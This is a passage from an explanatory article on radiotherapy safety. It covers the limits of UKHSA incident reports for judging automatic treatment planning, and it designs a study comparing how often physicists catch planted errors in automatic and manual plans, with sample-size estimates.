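Incident reports cover far more patients than any experiment. UK hospitals send them voluntarily to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which defines a radiotherapy event (RTE) as an unintended departure from the correct treatment or process, even if staff caught it in time. According to UKHSA's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report*, 57 providers sent 5,424 classified reports between April and July 2026. Of these, 1,325 (24.4%) were "good catches", in which somebody intercepted a potential incident. Another 138 (2.5%) were serious enough that a regulator had to be notified, although most involved extra imaging rather than the treatment itself.

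The reports do not record whether a person or software made the plan. *National patient safety radiotherapy event taxonomy*, UKHSA's coding guide, has 213 codes for where in the process something went wrong, and others for severity, causes, how staff detected the problem and the type of treatment, such as rotational or proton therapy. It has none for how the plan was made. Automatic contouring appears in only one code, which also covers hand-drawn contours and wrong margins. Three equipment codes mention "assistive artificial intelligence", but these cover setting it up, testing it before use and preparing its data files.

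Staff can mention planning software in their written description of an event, and under the guide, they should include equipment details where these apply. Searching the descriptions for the names of planning products would turn up useful examples, but would miss cases where the reporter left the software out because it didn't seem relevant, including cases where a checker had trusted it too much.

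UKHSA could add a code, though it might take a while to become useful. When the agency introduced codes for the type of treatment in May 2025, 5.5% of reports included one. By December, 41.7% did, according to its *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report* for 2024 and 2025.

Even with such a code, the reports could not provide a detection rate. UKHSA warns that they may not reflect how often events occur. Providers sent 26.8% more reports in April to July 2026 than in the previous four months, and the agency suggests that a national workshop on reporting may partly explain the rise. Over the two years in the biennial report, individual providers sent between 12 and 2,242 reports each. Those totals are not adjusted for provider size, but UKHSA also attributes some of the variation to reporting culture.

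UKHSA's counts in the biennial report have the same gaps as the near-miss log, so they don't give a reliable detection rate either. The report lists the checks at the end of planning 507 times as the step that detected an event and 925 times as a step that failed to stop one. Dividing 507 by the total of 1,432 gives 35%, close to the 38% from the log. However, the code used for these counts covers all checks at the end of planning, so the figure would not be specific to physics plan review even if the reports were complete.

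Changes over time can mislead for the same reason as the invented mismatches and margins. Good catches rose from 2,515 in 2021 to 3,139 in 2025, but their share of reports fell from 26.3% to 22.9% because other reports rose faster. Many of the additional other reports involved equipment that broke down during imaging or treatment, which no plan check could have prevented.

If UKHSA recorded how each plan was made, the most informative figure would probably be the share of reported planning errors that staff caught before treatment. A marked fall in that share would be a useful warning. Researchers could compare the share for automatic and manual plans within the same hospital, where the reporting culture is at least similar, and separately for each type of error. They would also need to know how many plans of each kind the hospital made, because UKHSA currently divides reports by attendances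 (6.4 per 1,000), and a patient may attend 20 times on a single plan.

### How to make a direct comparison

In a direct comparison, a planner would make a manual plan from each patient's scans, and the software would make an automatic one. Researchers would put the same error into both, for example a 3 mm margin where the physician had asked for 6 mm. Each physicist would see only one of each patient's two plans, chosen at random, so that she could not recognise an error she had already found. Overall, she would review equal numbers of automatic and manual plans.

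A test comparing the two workflows should include several types of error that can occur in both, such as a wrong scan, a misplaced isocentre, a dose mismatch and a wrong margin. Errors that only software or only people make should be tested separately, because they affect how many mistakes reach patients but cannot show whether the same mistake is harder to find in an automatic plan.

Researchers could also randomly label half of each kind of plan "automatic" and half "manual", as proposed earlier for testing trust. If physicists missed more errors in the automatically generated plans whichever label they carried, the cause would be something about the plans, such as an unfamiliar layout, rather than the physicists' attitude to software. The researchers should ask the physicists afterwards which labels they doubted.

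The researchers should include at least as many correct plans as faulty ones, so that they can measure false alarms. They should count an error as found only if the physicist identifies it, and they should publish this rule before they start. The physicists should come from several hospitals, and all of them should receive the same training and have used the software for some months.

The required size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The earlier estimate of about 370 reviews, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 67% to 57%, comes from the usual formula for the number of error reviews needed in each arm:

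n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.57 × 0.43) / (0.67 − 0.57)²

which comes to about 366. An error review is one physicist's attempt at one plan containing an error. With only 40 in each arm, a comparison could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 points, from 67% to 37%.

If separate groups of physicists checked the two kinds of plan, clustering would increase the sample size needed in each arm from 366 to about 512, assuming five errors per physicist and a correlation of 0.1 (a design effect of 1.4). Having the same physicists check both kinds is more efficient, because each physicist's carefulness then affects both arms and much of the variation between physicists cancels out.

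| Design | Error reviews per arm | Physicists needed |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews independent | 366 | 366 per arm, with one error each |
| Separate groups, five errors each, correlation 0.1 | 512 | 103 per arm, 206 in total |
| Same physicists in both arms, five errors each per arm, correlation 0.1 | About 330 | 66 in total |

The last row assumes that physicists who do well on manual plans do equally well on automatic ones. If physicists differ greatly in how much they trust software, less of the variation between them will cancel and the study will need more of them. A small pilot could estimate how much their trust differs.

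It is harder to make faulty plans as rare in a study as they are in practice. If half the plans were faulty, each of the 66 physicists would review 20 plans, which would take about 10 hours at 30 minutes each. If only 4% were faulty, as in Kiel, each would have to review 250 plans to see the same number of faulty ones. That would take about 125 hours, and few hospitals would release staff for that long.

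The researchers could instead insert the faulty plans into physicists' ordinary work, as the Yale researchers did with chart rounds. A physicist would then see one planted error among dozens of real plans, without spending much extra time. The hospital would need to reliably keep the planted plans away from the treatment machine, whether or not she caught the error. Putting false labels on real patients' plans would also be wrong, so the test of labels would have to stay in a separate experiment with mock patients.

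This would measure the detection rate but not the number of errors made. To count those, a team of experts would need to check every entry in a random sample of ordinary automatic and manual plans against the physician's instructions and the original scan. The experts would miss some errors too, but researchers could estimate how many by having two teams work independently and measuring how much their findings overlapped.
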